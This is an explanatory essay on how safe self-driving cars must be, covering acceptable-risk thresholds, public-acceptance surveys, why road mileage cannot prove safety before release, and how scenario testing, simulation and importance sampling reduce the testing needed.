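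Koopman's minimums include a positive risk balance and the absence of any defect that would justify a recall. The ADS should avoid trouble about as well as a competent commercial driver, follow industry safety standards, and obey traffic rules except where a reasonable person would depart from them. It should do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence. No identifiable group of road users should face a substantive increase in risk, and the transport system overall should not become more dangerous per head of population.

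The minimums catch different problems. A recall requires a specific defect, so a car that crashes unusually often for no reason anyone can find is still legally safe enough. Koopman imagines a fleet that drives like the average 18-year-old. The cars might have no specific defect to repair, but if they replaced most older drivers, the roads would become more dangerous, and only the overall count would show it.

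The list is hard to apply. A regulator could look for extra risk to children, cyclists, construction workers, wheelchair users and other groups. Suppose it tested 20 groups, each with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent. Even if no group was worse off, the regulator would have a 64% chance of finding harm to at least one. Requiring the increase in risk to be "substantive" helps, but someone still has to set a numerical threshold.

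The limits are also absolute, so Koopman considers a design that breaks one unacceptable however well it does on the others. That is reasonable for air and water, because people die without either. It is harder to defend for a fleet that prevents thousands of deaths but leads so many people to make extra journeys that deaths per head rise slightly. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay argues that if robotaxis let people take trips they could not take before, the value of those trips counts too. The reader adds that Americans could have fewer crashes with a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways, but would not accept it. Koopman wants everyone affected to have a say in where the thresholds lie, which is fair but could also give each group a veto.

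### Who bears the risk

In a milder example, Koopman supposes that affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, so about 22,600 would die each year. Total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000, because slightly more than two other people would survive for each extra pedestrian killed.

A utilitarian would accept that exchange if nothing better were available, because a passenger's life is worth as much as a pedestrian's. Society could then spend some of the gains on safer crossings. But the pedestrians who die can't be compensated, and there is often a better option, such as driving more slowly near pedestrians. The objection is much weaker if pedestrians also become safer, even if by less than passengers do, because nobody has moved a risk onto them.

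Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, do not choose to take the risk of a robotaxi. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* (2026) that any other industry would face far more independent assessment before exposing the public to a new technology of this kind. The utilitarian reply is that pedestrians do not approve each newly licensed teenage driver either. Keeping the cars off the road also imposes a risk on the people they would have saved, who have not agreed to it.

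This is a good answer to anyone who thinks each pedestrian should have a veto, but it is less convincing about consent through public institutions. Voters can change the rules on licences and drunk driving, and most people who bear the risk from human drivers also drive or ride in cars. A robotaxi company that decides for itself when its software is ready has no comparable permission. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) proposes that releasing cars somewhat less safe than human drivers might save more lives in the end, because the cars would improve faster. Consent matters most for this proposal. The people hurt in the early years would be taking an extra risk for the benefit of others later, and doctors running a drug trial would need their consent first.

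The lives saved are also hard to see. In the first year of the early release calculated above, self-driving cars cover an average of 1% of miles and are about 13% safer than human drivers. About 350 people die in their crashes, compared with about 400 if humans had driven those miles. Nobody can identify the roughly 50 people saved, whereas the 350 who died have names and families. Koopman thinks no statistic will outweigh a picture of a child on a sled who was hit in a crosswalk because the software had never encountered a child on a sled before.

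To a utilitarian, the lives of the 50 survivors count just as much, even though we don't know who they are. That seems right, but the 350 deaths certainly happened, while the 50 survivors are an estimate. If human drivers would have caused 350 deaths instead of 400, there would be no benefit. A fleet that was 95% safer would still be safer than human drivers even if that estimate were much further off, so named victims are a better reason for caution when the claimed improvement is small.

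Utilitarians also have to count how the public reacts, even if they think the reaction is unreasonable. Kalra told RAND that a major backlash after a crash could halt the industry and perhaps cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. By the table's rough figures, waiting until 2030 saves more lives if the chance of a backlash exceeds about 30%, assuming that the backlash would keep the cars off the road until 2040 and that developers could make them 90% safer by 2030 without mass release.

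Koopman and the utilitarians mostly agree about blame. A death is equally bad whoever caused it, so a company shouldn't be able to dismiss a crash by showing that another driver was at fault. If someone runs a red light and the ADS has time to stop but doesn't, the other driver is to blame, but the ADS has still failed. Koopman would sort crashes by whether the ADS could reasonably have avoided them.

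His own list reintroduces blame, however, since conduct that could lose a person their licence is more or less blameworthy. Such conduct matters partly because a car that runs red lights will eventually hit someone. Many people would also say that a pedestrian killed by a car running a red light has been wronged in a way that the victim of an unavoidable crash has not. A strict utilitarian can allow for this only indirectly, through the fines and lawsuits that give developers a reason to fix their software.

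### What people say they would accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China to measure how much safer the public wants self-driving vehicles to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, they concluded that these vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Each participant considered only one kind of vehicle and rated how acceptable they found risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle and derived the figure by comparing the risks that the same share of people would accept.

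In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent later used the method with 549 people in South Korea. Half the participants would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about one per 455,000 from self-driving vehicles. Across several levels of acceptance, the accepted risk from human driving averaged 5.5 times that from self-driving vehicles, compared with 4.7 times in the earlier Chinese data.

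Those answers are hard to use as a safety standard. South Korea's road death rate was about eight times what half the participants said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times, yet people in both countries still travel by road. The ratio between the death rates participants would accept from self-driving and human-driven vehicles is probably more informative than either rate alone, although the samples weren't representative and the researchers note that people struggle with very small numbers.

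To check the ratio in another way, the same team told Korean students that a self-driving taxi was as safe as the average human driver. The students rated their willingness to ride in it at 4.64 out of 10, against 6.12 for a taxi with a driver. Lower trust seemed to explain the difference in how acceptable they found the risk, but fear did not. The team told a further 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and they found its risk about as acceptable as other students had found the human driver's. That fits the survey, but nobody tested a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might have been enough.

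People who overrate their own driving have another reason not to adopt self-driving cars. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains that a car slightly safer than average should appeal to average and below-average drivers, but hardly anyone thinks they are one. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. This overconfidence and a distrust of algorithms made consumers unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high, perhaps unrealistic, safety standards. The biases were hard to change, and the researchers suggested that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

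We can learn more from these experiments about passengers and buyers than about people who merely share the road. Someone's willingness to ride in a robotaxi might not match their willingness to have one driving past them or outside a child's school. The more recent surveys that Koopman cites measure attitudes, not how many deaths people would tolerate. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, most respondents were still afraid of self-driving technology. Yoshida and Koopman also cite a J.D. Power study in which people's expectations of safety and transparency rose as they learned more about automation.

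At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was asked whether the public would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if self-driving vehicles had reduced traffic deaths. She replied "I think that society will", according to *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*. She also said that Waymo worries about the days when this happens, plans for when they will come, not whether, and does not think in terms of how many incidents are allowable. Slashdot's headline, *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*, is close to her answer but leaves out the hypothetical question.

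She predicted how the public would react but did not address whether it ought to accept the death. She may well be right about a single death in a crash that a good driver could not have avoided. But people react to more than the number of deaths. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, who survived, and the state accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

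## Why can road testing not prove safety before release?

A developer could try to show that a car meets a regulator's acceptable death rate by driving it a very long way and counting the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance required. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

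### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of causing a death in every mile it drives. Its chance of driving one mile without causing a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without causing one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is tiny. A long run without a death is convincing only if a car with an unacceptable rate would be unlikely to complete it by luck. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a 5% chance, so the tester sets e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05. This makes rn almost exactly 3, so the car must drive about 3/r miles without causing a death.

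If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the test requires 275 million miles without a death. A lower death rate makes the test longer, so the British rate of about 0.48 per 100 million miles would require about 620 million. More common events require far less driving. RAND's figures are 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

If a death occurred during the test, the fleet could still support the same claim, but it would need to drive much farther, for a total of about 435 million miles with one death or about 580 million with two.

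Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet 20% safer would have only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A death during the test is therefore only weak evidence against a car, even though a clean record over that distance is strong evidence for it. Testers could cut the distance to 64 million miles by requiring only 50% confidence, as carmakers sometimes do for components, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

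### Why a closer answer takes billions of miles

Any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, so a regulator may prefer an estimate of the death rate to a run without deaths. The estimate is more precise when there are more deaths to count, because chance typically moves a count of x deaths up or down by about √x, which is a smaller fraction of a larger count. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths, which would take RAND's hundred cars 400 years.

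Showing that the fleet is better than human drivers takes even longer if the improvement is small. RAND calculates the miles needed as n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))², where r₀ is the human death rate per mile and r₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no better than humans to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that is better an 80% chance of passing. A 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles to show. The often-quoted figure of 5 billion leaves out the 0.842, so a fleet that is 20% better would fail the test half the time.

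The gap between the two rates is squared, so a gap a quarter of the size takes roughly 16 times as many miles. The first two rows of this table use RAND's formula. The other two use exact probabilities because the formula becomes unreliable when there are few deaths to count.

| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Deaths expected in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 9,800 years | 2,200 |
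| 20% | 11 billion | 520 years | 99 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 81 years | 10 |
| 90% | 435 million | 20 years | 0.5 |

A test in which 99 people are likely to die would do little to protect the public before release. Human drivers would have killed about 124 people over the same distance, so the test might still save lives if it replaced ordinary journeys, but the public would already be exposed to the cars' risks. The human death rate would also change over 500 years. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

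Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by applying the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to events as rare as fatal crashes. Using real crash data, he calculates that only millions of miles are needed in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where few people die on the roads. The bell curve is indeed unreliable when deaths are few, but the error understates the miles needed. For a fleet 90% safer than humans, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, although even a perfect car would need 275 million. The 11 billion figure is still sound because it involves about 99 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on the bell curve at all.

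In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, the technology writer Brad Templeton notes that RAND's researchers concluded only that road testing would not be enough by itself, and that journalists and commentators turned this into a belief that nobody could ever test the cars. He adds that a car ten times as safe as humans would need much less test driving, but he did not expect the first cars to be that safe. Even if one were, its developer would not know that in advance.

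### The same result for aircraft software

Computer scientists had reached much the same conclusion about aircraft more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated that testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies side by side for 114 years, before they could expect to see one failure.

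They also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would be quicker. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on any one input was 98% after testers had removed the first bug and 0.08% after they had removed the sixth. The target was a few failures per thousand trillion inputs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

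*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

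They also argued that someone who has seen software run without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By that reasoning, a car that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. If the developer has good evidence from other sources, it would improve those odds.

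*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applied the argument to cars. In its example, a million cars each drive for an hour a day, and the target is one catastrophic computer failure across the fleet every 1,000 days. That is one failure per billion hours, so the developer needs at least a billion hours of testing. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the three billion failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence, which would take a hundred cars about 3,400 years of nonstop driving. The total is so large partly because the target is a hundred times as strict as the EU's indicative figure.

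Bridge builders avoid much of this problem by testing with heavy loads. A bridge that holds 80 tonnes will also hold 40, so a short test can replace years of ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought to try, and a car that copes with a very busy junction may still fail at a quiet one.

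Aviation authorities have responded by judging software on how the developer designed, wrote and checked it, without a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that gives no advice on predicting software reliability, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini thought that good practice gave far less assurance than was needed, although large airliners have since built up a very good record. British nuclear inspectors were more cautious. Whatever the evidence, they would not accept that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so any plant that needed greater reliability also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

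In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that RAND cited neither of these earlier papers. He still thought that RAND's calculations were right and that starting from prior beliefs, as Littlewood and Strigini did, would give similar answers.

### What the sums take for granted

All these calculations assume that deaths are independent events, that test miles are a fair sample of later driving, and that the car stays the same throughout. Real driving breaks each assumption, usually in a way that weakens the evidence.

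Deaths are not independent when one crash kills several people or one storm affects many cars running the same software. If every fatal event killed five people, there would be a fifth as many events as deaths, and a fleet would have to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles to rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers. Similarly, a thousand cars passing the same junction on a sunny afternoon provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

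Test miles are a fair sample only if they have the same mix of roads and hazards as the miles driven after release. Interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of fatal crashes, so a mile on an interstate is less than half as likely to involve a fatal crash as a mile elsewhere. A developer who wanted to build up mileage quickly would choose interstates because they are fast, but those miles would provide little evidence about safety on city streets.

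Moving to a new city changes both the human death rate used as a benchmark and the hazards a vehicle meets. Koopman (2024) notes that deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between American states, so the benchmark may be much lower in the new city. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives examples of local hazards, including families walking to worship on Friday evenings and the "Pittsburgh Left", a custom of letting an oncoming driver turn left as the light goes green. Suppose that a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death in Phoenix and then 10 million in Pittsburgh. If the Phoenix miles were no evidence about Pittsburgh, the developer could say only that the death rate there was below about 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate. The Phoenix miles are some evidence, because people step off kerbs in both cities, but nobody has a formula for how much.

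Koopman warned the mailing list that each software update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate earlier experience. Driving 275 million miles on each weekly version would take about 65,000 cars running day and night at 25 mph. Chambers (2025), a systems engineer in the same discussion, took the strictest position, arguing that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter cancels any claim based on safe operating hours. He cited a 2019 failure at Cloudflare, an internet services company, where one faulty firewall rule took a large part of the web offline.

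That position is too strict for most updates. After a street name is corrected on the map, millions of miles of earlier driving are still evidence of how the car brakes. But the developer has to show that the change is as limited as it looks, which is difficult in a neural network where the same parameters affect many kinds of behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that a bad repair to ordinary software can do any amount of damage. They saw no way to be confident that a repair had done no harm except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Fixing faults quickly therefore probably makes the car safer, but it also makes the mileage record less useful as evidence.

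### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Fixing faults may also do little for safety if most of the danger comes from the heavy tail of rare hazards that Koopman and Widen warned about. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise about once in a million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

The first car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise. It meets each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds. Even after the engineers fix all of the 1,000 or so surprises that the test reveals, the car goes only 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million.

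Real driving probably involves a mixture of common and rare surprises. If half of the danger came from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones, the first billion miles of testing and repair would roughly double the distance between surprises, to about 2 million miles. The next billion would add only about 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that a simple routine of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

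A developer can roughly gauge how heavy the tail is by counting repeats. Engineers record each surprise by kind, and if most of the latest ones match a kind already recorded, little remains to be found. If nearly all are new, most of the danger comes from kinds the engineers have not yet seen. In Koopman's second example, only about five of the 1,000 surprises would be repeats. Counting repeats works only if the engineers sort the surprises consistently, and they could easily disagree about whether a child on a sled and a child on a scooter count as one kind or two.

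Ordinary software can have a heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Whether self-driving cars are like this is less certain, and Koopman's 2018 slides had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He has since become more confident, and now argues that rare situations will keep turning up because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may contain plenty of stop signs, poles and people but very few examples of them combined in this way.

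As a fleet grows and spreads to more cities, it will meet more of these arrangements, so it can have more embarrassing incidents even while its rate per mile falls. Koopman thinks catching enough of them will take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. This is one engineer's judgment, and nobody has published data on how often the same arrangements recur, which would be needed to test it.

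### Can smaller crashes stand in for deaths?

Alexander Hars, who writes the website Driverless Future, argued in September 2016 that RAND had misapplied the statistics. He objected mainly that RAND treated deaths, injuries and minor crashes as separate questions when they are closely related. A car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. Ordinary crashes are far more common, so a developer could learn a great deal from a few million miles. By his calculation, 5.4 million miles without an injury crash, or 1.5 million without a police-reported crash, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car matches human drivers on those measures.

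This is a good reason to look at more than deaths, and frequent collisions would be grounds for suspicion long before a car killed anyone. But crash counts can stand in for deaths only if an ADS's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. On RAND's figures, people have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If an ADS crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill someone, deaths would rise by half. The developer would need to count deaths to find out how deadly its crashes are, and Hars hoped to avoid that slow task.

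Hars found it very hard to think of a plausible reason why a machine would have far fewer minor crashes than humans but many more deaths. One reason is that fast reactions prevent many low-speed bumps, while a car that fails to recognise an obstacle may hit it without braking. The collisions with crossing vehicles under Tesla's Autopilot suggest that the worry is realistic, although Autopilot is a driver assistance system. Koopman compares the problem to a lottery, where someone who studied a million tickets would learn a lot about the small prizes but would probably never see the jackpot. Counting serious injuries is a reasonable compromise, because they are more common than deaths and resemble them more closely than minor damage does.

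He was also right that miles are a crude unit. A car can cover many miles on an empty highway without having to make a decision, so he suggested counting the intersections it passes, and he wanted Google to separate its mileage by type of road. These changes would make the sample fairer, but deaths would still be just as rare. He also found a small mistake in RAND's calculation. RAND counted deaths, but one crash can cause several, so it should have counted fatal crashes, which are independent events. Correcting this slightly strengthens RAND's case by raising the required distance from 275 million miles to 291 million.

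Hars's last statistical objection was that the failure rate is not constant, because a company can repair or ground its whole fleet as soon as one car reveals a defect. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a fatal accident about every 9 million miles, so 1,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day would probably reveal the problem within a couple of months. But someone would have to die first, and although fleet-wide repairs limit the harm from an unsafe car, they don't show before release that the car is safe. A repair also changes the system being tested, so the miles driven before it no longer count in full.

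### Proof beforehand and a record afterwards

The security writer Bruce Schneier brought RAND's report back into discussion in December 2025 with *AI vs. Human Drivers*, and people on the mailing list discussed it a week later. Jones (2025), a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why RAND had imagined only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 mph, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

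Strigini (2025), who wrote the 1993 paper with Littlewood, replied that Jones was answering a different question from RAND's. RAND asked how a developer could argue that a vehicle is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, while Jones described how to find out whether vehicles already in wide use had proved safe enough. Strigini compared this with airliners. American regulators can see from past records that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they consider a new type for approval, they must judge whether it will do as well or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

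Jones's arithmetic is correct, but Strigini's distinction explains why it doesn't help decide whether to release the cars. A hundred thousand cars in daily use on public roads have already been released, even if their owner doesn't call it a release. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles come close to the distance in RAND's simplest test, but the company drove nearly all of them by running a taxi service.

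Evidence from before and after release overlaps when a company expands in stages. The performance of the first thousand cars on the road is evidence about the next ten thousand before those are released. That evidence is strongest if the new cars run the same software on the same streets, and much weaker if the company also enters snowy cities or adds freeways. It also does not protect the people who share the road with the first thousand cars.

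### The person in the test car

Companies have usually protected those people by putting a safety driver in the car, a trained employee who watches the road and takes over when the software goes wrong. The crash rate in testing then depends on the rate of dangerous software mistakes multiplied by the fraction that the safety driver fails to correct. But improving the software can make the safety driver worse at catching mistakes, because someone who has had nothing to do for weeks has less reason to pay attention than someone who has to correct the car every few minutes.

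An invented example shows how this can increase the danger.

| Stage of development | Miles between dangerous mistakes | Mistakes the safety driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| Middle | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 200,000 |
| Late | 1 million | 1 in 2 | 2 million |

By the middle stage, the software makes a thousandth as many mistakes as it did at the start, yet the car crashes five times as often. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles, so the test car is safer than a human driver at the early and late stages but more than twice as dangerous at the middle stage. Nobody knows the real numbers for any company, and the middle stage does not have to be worse if the safety driver stays alert. But a manager who sees the software improving may be tempted to relax supervision when it should become stricter, for example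 by cutting the crew from two people to one.

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Driving 275 million miles at 25 mph would take 11 million hours of supervision. That is about 5,500 people working full time for a year, and most of them would have very little to do.

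Even if every safety driver stayed alert, the test record would measure the software and the driver together. Developers try to separate the two by working out afterwards whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. This reconstruction depends on how accurately they can model the car, the road and the other people on it.

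## How far can simulation and scenario testing reduce the miles needed?

Most test miles reveal little about a car's safety because nothing dangerous happens in them. Developers therefore set up dangerous situations thousands of times, mostly in simulation, and use the results to estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic. A good estimate could replace a lot of driving. But the developers have to know which situations to include and how often each occurs, and the simulated car has to fail about as often as the real one would.

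### Adding up the risk

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the usual procedure. Engineers begin by collecting scenarios, which are short episodes of traffic such as a car cutting in from the next lane. They take these from crash records, recordings of everyday driving and expert suggestions. They then use the recordings to estimate each scenario's exposure, or how often a car encounters it.

The engineers then vary the details of each scenario. In a cut-in, these might be the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds, and each combination of values makes one test. After running the ADS through the tests, they work out how likely it is to crash in that scenario, giving common combinations more weight than rare ones. They also work out how badly a crash would hurt people. They multiply exposure, crash probability and severity to get the risk from one scenario, then add up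 the risks from all the scenarios in the ODD to get the car's total risk.

The figures in this example are invented, and severity is the chance that a crash seriously injures somebody.

| Scenario | Times met per million miles | Chance of a crash each time | Severity | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.004 |
| Oncoming car turns across the path | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 0.010 |
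| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | 0.039 |

By this estimate, the car would seriously injure someone about once in 26 million miles, so it would easily meet a limit of one serious injury in 10 million miles.

Now suppose the engineers forgot about floods. The car meets deep water on a fast road twice per million miles, drives into it half the time, and seriously injures someone in a tenth of the cases where it drives in. That adds 0.1 serious injuries per million miles. The true total is 0.139, or one serious injury in about 7 million miles, so the car fails. Every figure in the table is still correct, and running each of the three scenarios another million times would only make the 0.039 more precise.

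Recordings of ordinary driving may not reveal the omission either. If floods occur on average twice per million miles, there is about a 14% chance that a million miles of recordings contain none.

### Shrinking what nobody knows about

ISO 21448 covers systems that misjudge a situation even though every part is working. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the car. A cut-in that the car handles well is known and safe. If testing shows that the car brakes too late for pedestrians stepping out, that situation is known and hazardous, and the engineers must improve the design or restrict where the car can drive. The forgotten flood is unknown and hazardous. Many other situations are unknown and safe, because nobody has considered them but the car would handle them safely.

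The aim is to find unknown hazards and then make them safe. Nobody can count unknown hazards, so a team has to argue indirectly that few are left, or that the car will rarely meet them. The team can search for new failures on varied roads and in simulation, and show that it is finding fewer. It can also show that the car drives a set distance without any hazardous behaviour. For 95% confidence, the standard calculates this distance as RAND does, by dividing about 3 by the acceptable rate of such behaviour.

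Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason, which could cause the car behind to hit it. The acceptable rate is based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If the system brakes wrongly during the test, it fails, and the engineers may have to modify it and start again. For an ADS, the same calculation gives distances too long to drive. Yet a draft technical specification suggests that self-driving cars with a person ready to take over need only about as much road testing as the best current driver assistance. That amount may be affordable, but it doesn't follow from the calculation.

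The team reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed. One is to split a hazard into its trigger and the car's response. Suppose the limit is one failure to brake for a pedestrian stepping out in every 10 million miles. Testing this directly takes 30 million miles without a failure. But if recordings show that pedestrians step out at most once in 2,000 miles, the developer needs to show only that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 5,000 of those encounters. That takes about 18,400 encounters without a failure, which the developer could stage on a track or in simulation. With 97.5% confidence in both the encounter rate and the failure rate, the developer has at least 95% confidence in the overall result.

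This is a huge saving, but it depends on the staged pedestrians being a fair sample of real ones. How often the trigger occurs may also depend on the car. Betschinske and colleagues pass on a warning that a system that drives continuously affects the situations it gets into. For example, other drivers may cut in more often when an ADS leaves long gaps ahead of it, so recordings of human driving would understate how often this happens.

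Another way to reduce the miles needed is to rely on redundant sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But if fog that blinds both sensors causes 1% of each one's misses, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal that their misses overlap.

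The other methods include accepting less certainty, choosing routes with more hazards, and replacing test drives with simulated ones. Accepting less certainty is easy to apply but gives a weaker result. The team rated simulated driving high for how clearly its benefit can be calculated but low for readiness, because essential data or checks are missing. It concluded that none of the ten methods could fully replace road testing. The team acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgments, and Continental, a supplier of driver assistance systems, funded the work. The main example was emergency braking, a much narrower task than driving a robotaxi, so the gaps are probably wider for an ADS.

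### Scenarios or miles?

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testing chosen scenarios is not always more efficient than waiting for them to happen. They adapt a 1998 model of software testing that Strigini, a member of the team, helped develop. They measure safety by the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Testers calculate this by multiplying the chance of failure in each kind of scenario by that kind's share of driving, then adding up the results.

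Either scenario testing or random driving can be better at finding a fault, depending on how common the affected kind of scenario is. In an invented example, a developer divides driving into 100 kinds of scenario and has time for 10,000 tests. The car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1% of cases of one kind. Scenario testing gives each kind 100 tests, while random driving gives common kinds more tests than rare ones.

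| Share of driving taken up by the faulty kind | Chance that scenario testing finds the fault | Chance that random driving finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 63% | Almost 100% |

Scenario testing is better at finding the rare fault, but it has more than a one in three chance of missing the common fault, which would cause 200 times as many failures on the road. A developer could reduce this risk by testing common scenarios more, but would need to know how common they are.

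Many developers decide when to stop testing by measuring coverage, the proportion of listed situations they have tested. Zhao and colleagues object that even 100% coverage doesn't show how likely the car is to crash. In the example, 100 tests of every kind would count as complete coverage whether or not they found the fault.

### Making rare crashes common

If crashes are rare in simulation, as they are on real roads, observing enough of them takes a very large amount of simulated driving. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 simulated passes, and the ADS crashes in a tenth of those cases. The ADS then crashes once in a million passes, so observing 100 crashes takes about 100 million passes.

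Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the crash rate with fewer runs. The tester makes the dangerous cut-in happen in half of all runs, which is 50,000 times as often as in real traffic, and corrects for this by counting each resulting crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Those 100 crashes count as 0.002 of a crash, and dividing by 2,000 runs gives one crash in a million passes. Without importance sampling, the same estimate would take 50,000 times as many runs.

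The correction works only if the tester knows how often dangerous cut-ins happen. If they are three times as common on the road as in the recordings, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error.

The method can also miss crashes that the tester didn't expect. Suppose the ADS has a second fault, which makes it crash in one of every million ordinary passes with no cut-in. This doubles its true crash rate, but the 2,000 runs include only about 1,000 ordinary passes, so there is a 99.9% chance that the second fault won't show up. In about one in a thousand such tests, it will show up and make the estimate roughly 500 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over many repeated tests is correct, but almost every individual test would give half the true rate.

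In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained a neural network to choose when to make a nearby car do something dangerous, such as cutting in or braking. The other cars drove normally, in simulated traffic based on recordings of human drivers. The network's reward was higher when its choices made the estimated crash rate vary less from test to test.

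This is hard for a network to learn because little of the training data involves danger. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments, which in one exercise made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined the rest together. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes.

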